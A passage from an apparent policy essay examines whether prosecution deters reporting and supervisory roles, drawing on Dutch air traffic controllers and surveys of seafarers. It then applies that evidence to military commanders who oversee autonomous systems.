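Prosecutions provide evidence about people with more to lose than experimental subjects. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when they saw a vehicle towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. According to Moxon, a reporter for Flight International, the court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them.

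Controllers' reports of incidents then fell by half, even though the three controllers received no punishment. Their colleagues were apparently reacting to the prospect of a trial. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control agency, dates the convictions to 2002 and writes that the case is still one of the few reported of its kind.

The evidence is limited because it compares one country's reports before and after a prosecution, and the figures come from an employer that wanted the law to change. In 2004, Flight International noted that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, had seen no similar fall across Europe, although its central reporting system was still new.

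A controller who stops filing reports stays in the role without demanding control, and reduces the evidence against themselves. This serves the same purpose as defensive paperwork but does more harm, because institutions find out that a system is dangerous through reports of small failures. The French court that convicted Air France relied partly on the airline's neglect of its pilots' reports of icing. If those pilots had kept quiet to protect themselves, the court would have had less evidence against the company.

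The Dutch responded by lowering the risk of reporting. Under an arrangement in use since 2007, the state does not prosecute people for unintentional breaches it learned of only from their own reports, unless they were negligent. A report can't be used as evidence against the person who made it. Prosecutors can still act on intent or gross negligence, and they discuss borderline cases with the industry four times a year. LVNL reports that Dutch commercial aviation has had no prosecutions for more than ten years and that LVNL now has an "excellent reporting culture". It was recommending the scheme to other agencies at the time and gave no figures for the recovery in reporting, but the sequence fits the idea that people report more when they have less to fear.

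### Ships' officers who think about leaving

There is less evidence on whether prosecutions keep people out of a profession. Flight International raised the concern that controllers would leave or never apply, but it gave no numbers. Seafarers' organisations have surveyed their members. In 2018, 87 percent of respondents told their union that they worried about criminal prosecution, slightly down from 92 percent in 2010, according to Nautilus International's *Nautilus survey reveals continued fears over criminalisation*. But the share who said the threat affected their desire to stay at sea rose from 66 to 70 percent. Only 15 percent had been directly involved in any legal action, and only a fifth of that action was criminal.

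A larger survey, conducted over the 12 months to February 2012, drew 3,480 seafarers of 68 nationalities, according to Maritime Professional's *SRI Survey*. Almost 24 percent of the ships' masters who took part had faced criminal charges, MarineLink reports. Seafarers' Rights International's *Justice for Seafarers?*, which presents the same survey, reports that 46 percent of those who answered the question would be reluctant to cooperate fully with accident inquiries. This reluctance resembles the Dutch controllers' silence, though the seafarers were predicting their own behavior.

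Masters face the greatest risk on a ship, accounting for 63 percent of the criminal cases counted by a trade association of ship managers, according to gCaptain's *InterManager launches campaign to tackle criminalization of seafarers*. Linington's *Is the criminalisation of shipmasters following incidents now an occupational hazard* (2018) reports that arrests of masters were starting to deter seafarers from rising through the ranks. Sailors who decline to become masters are avoiding the supervisory role, even if they stay at sea.

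These figures are self-reported, and a union has an interest in publicising its members' fears. Seafarers may also want to leave the sea for other reasons, such as pay or months away from family. The charges often concern oil spills or drugs, not automation. But many seafarers fear prosecution for circumstances outside their control, according to Seafarers' Rights International's *New report on criminalisation from Nautilus International*, and the same prospect makes a nominal supervisor's position unattractive.

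### How far this applies to commanders

None of these experiments and surveys measured whether military commanders avoid supervising autonomous systems. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed American officers about their trust in AI-enabled weapons, but an officer may trust a weapon to work well and still not want to be held responsible for it.

The student experiments are most useful on attention, because Bainbridge's limits on vigilance apply to soldiers as much as to students. The tendency to follow a machine that sounds confident probably does too. The experiments are a poor guide to whether someone would take a job, because a student risks an uncomfortable interview and can go home after an hour, while a commander risks her career, and occasionally a criminal conviction, over a tour of many months. A commander can also change the rules of engagement, send a subordinate to check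 or refer the decision to a general, which a student at a screen cannot do.

Controllers and ships' masters are closer to commanders because they are trained professionals responsible for real lives. The Dutch finding probably applies in part to military units, since they also depend on people to report faults, and a soldier who reports one may be describing her own mistake to the superior who assesses her. The findings on leaving the profession apply less well because a ship's officer can decline the next contract, but an army officer has a service obligation and may need a command to be promoted.

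In the worked example, ambition makes the post worth more to her. If she values it at 5 instead of 2 and the burden of control is 3, she accepts the nominal role until the harm from blame reaches 250, demands control from there to about 333, and refuses only above that. Ambition therefore makes refusal rarer and could make an officer press harder for control. But it also makes her more reluctant to annoy the superior who would have to grant the request and who decides on her promotion, which raises the burden of control.

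Open refusal is probably the least common response among commanders. They are more likely to turn to paperwork, stay silent or pass decisions upward, because they can do all of these without disobeying anyone. The US Navy's return to physical throttles shows that demands for control can succeed, but the sailors who asked for them were answering the Navy's own survey after ten people had died. Each of them risked almost nothing by asking, whereas an officer who asks alone before any accident risks much more.

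Armed forces could test these guesses with data many of them probably already have. They could compare, before and after a well-publicised punishment, how many officers volunteered for supervisory posts, how often crews switched a system to manual, and how many faults they reported. Fewer volunteers would suggest avoidance, while fewer reported faults without better equipment or training would suggest that officers were protecting themselves instead.
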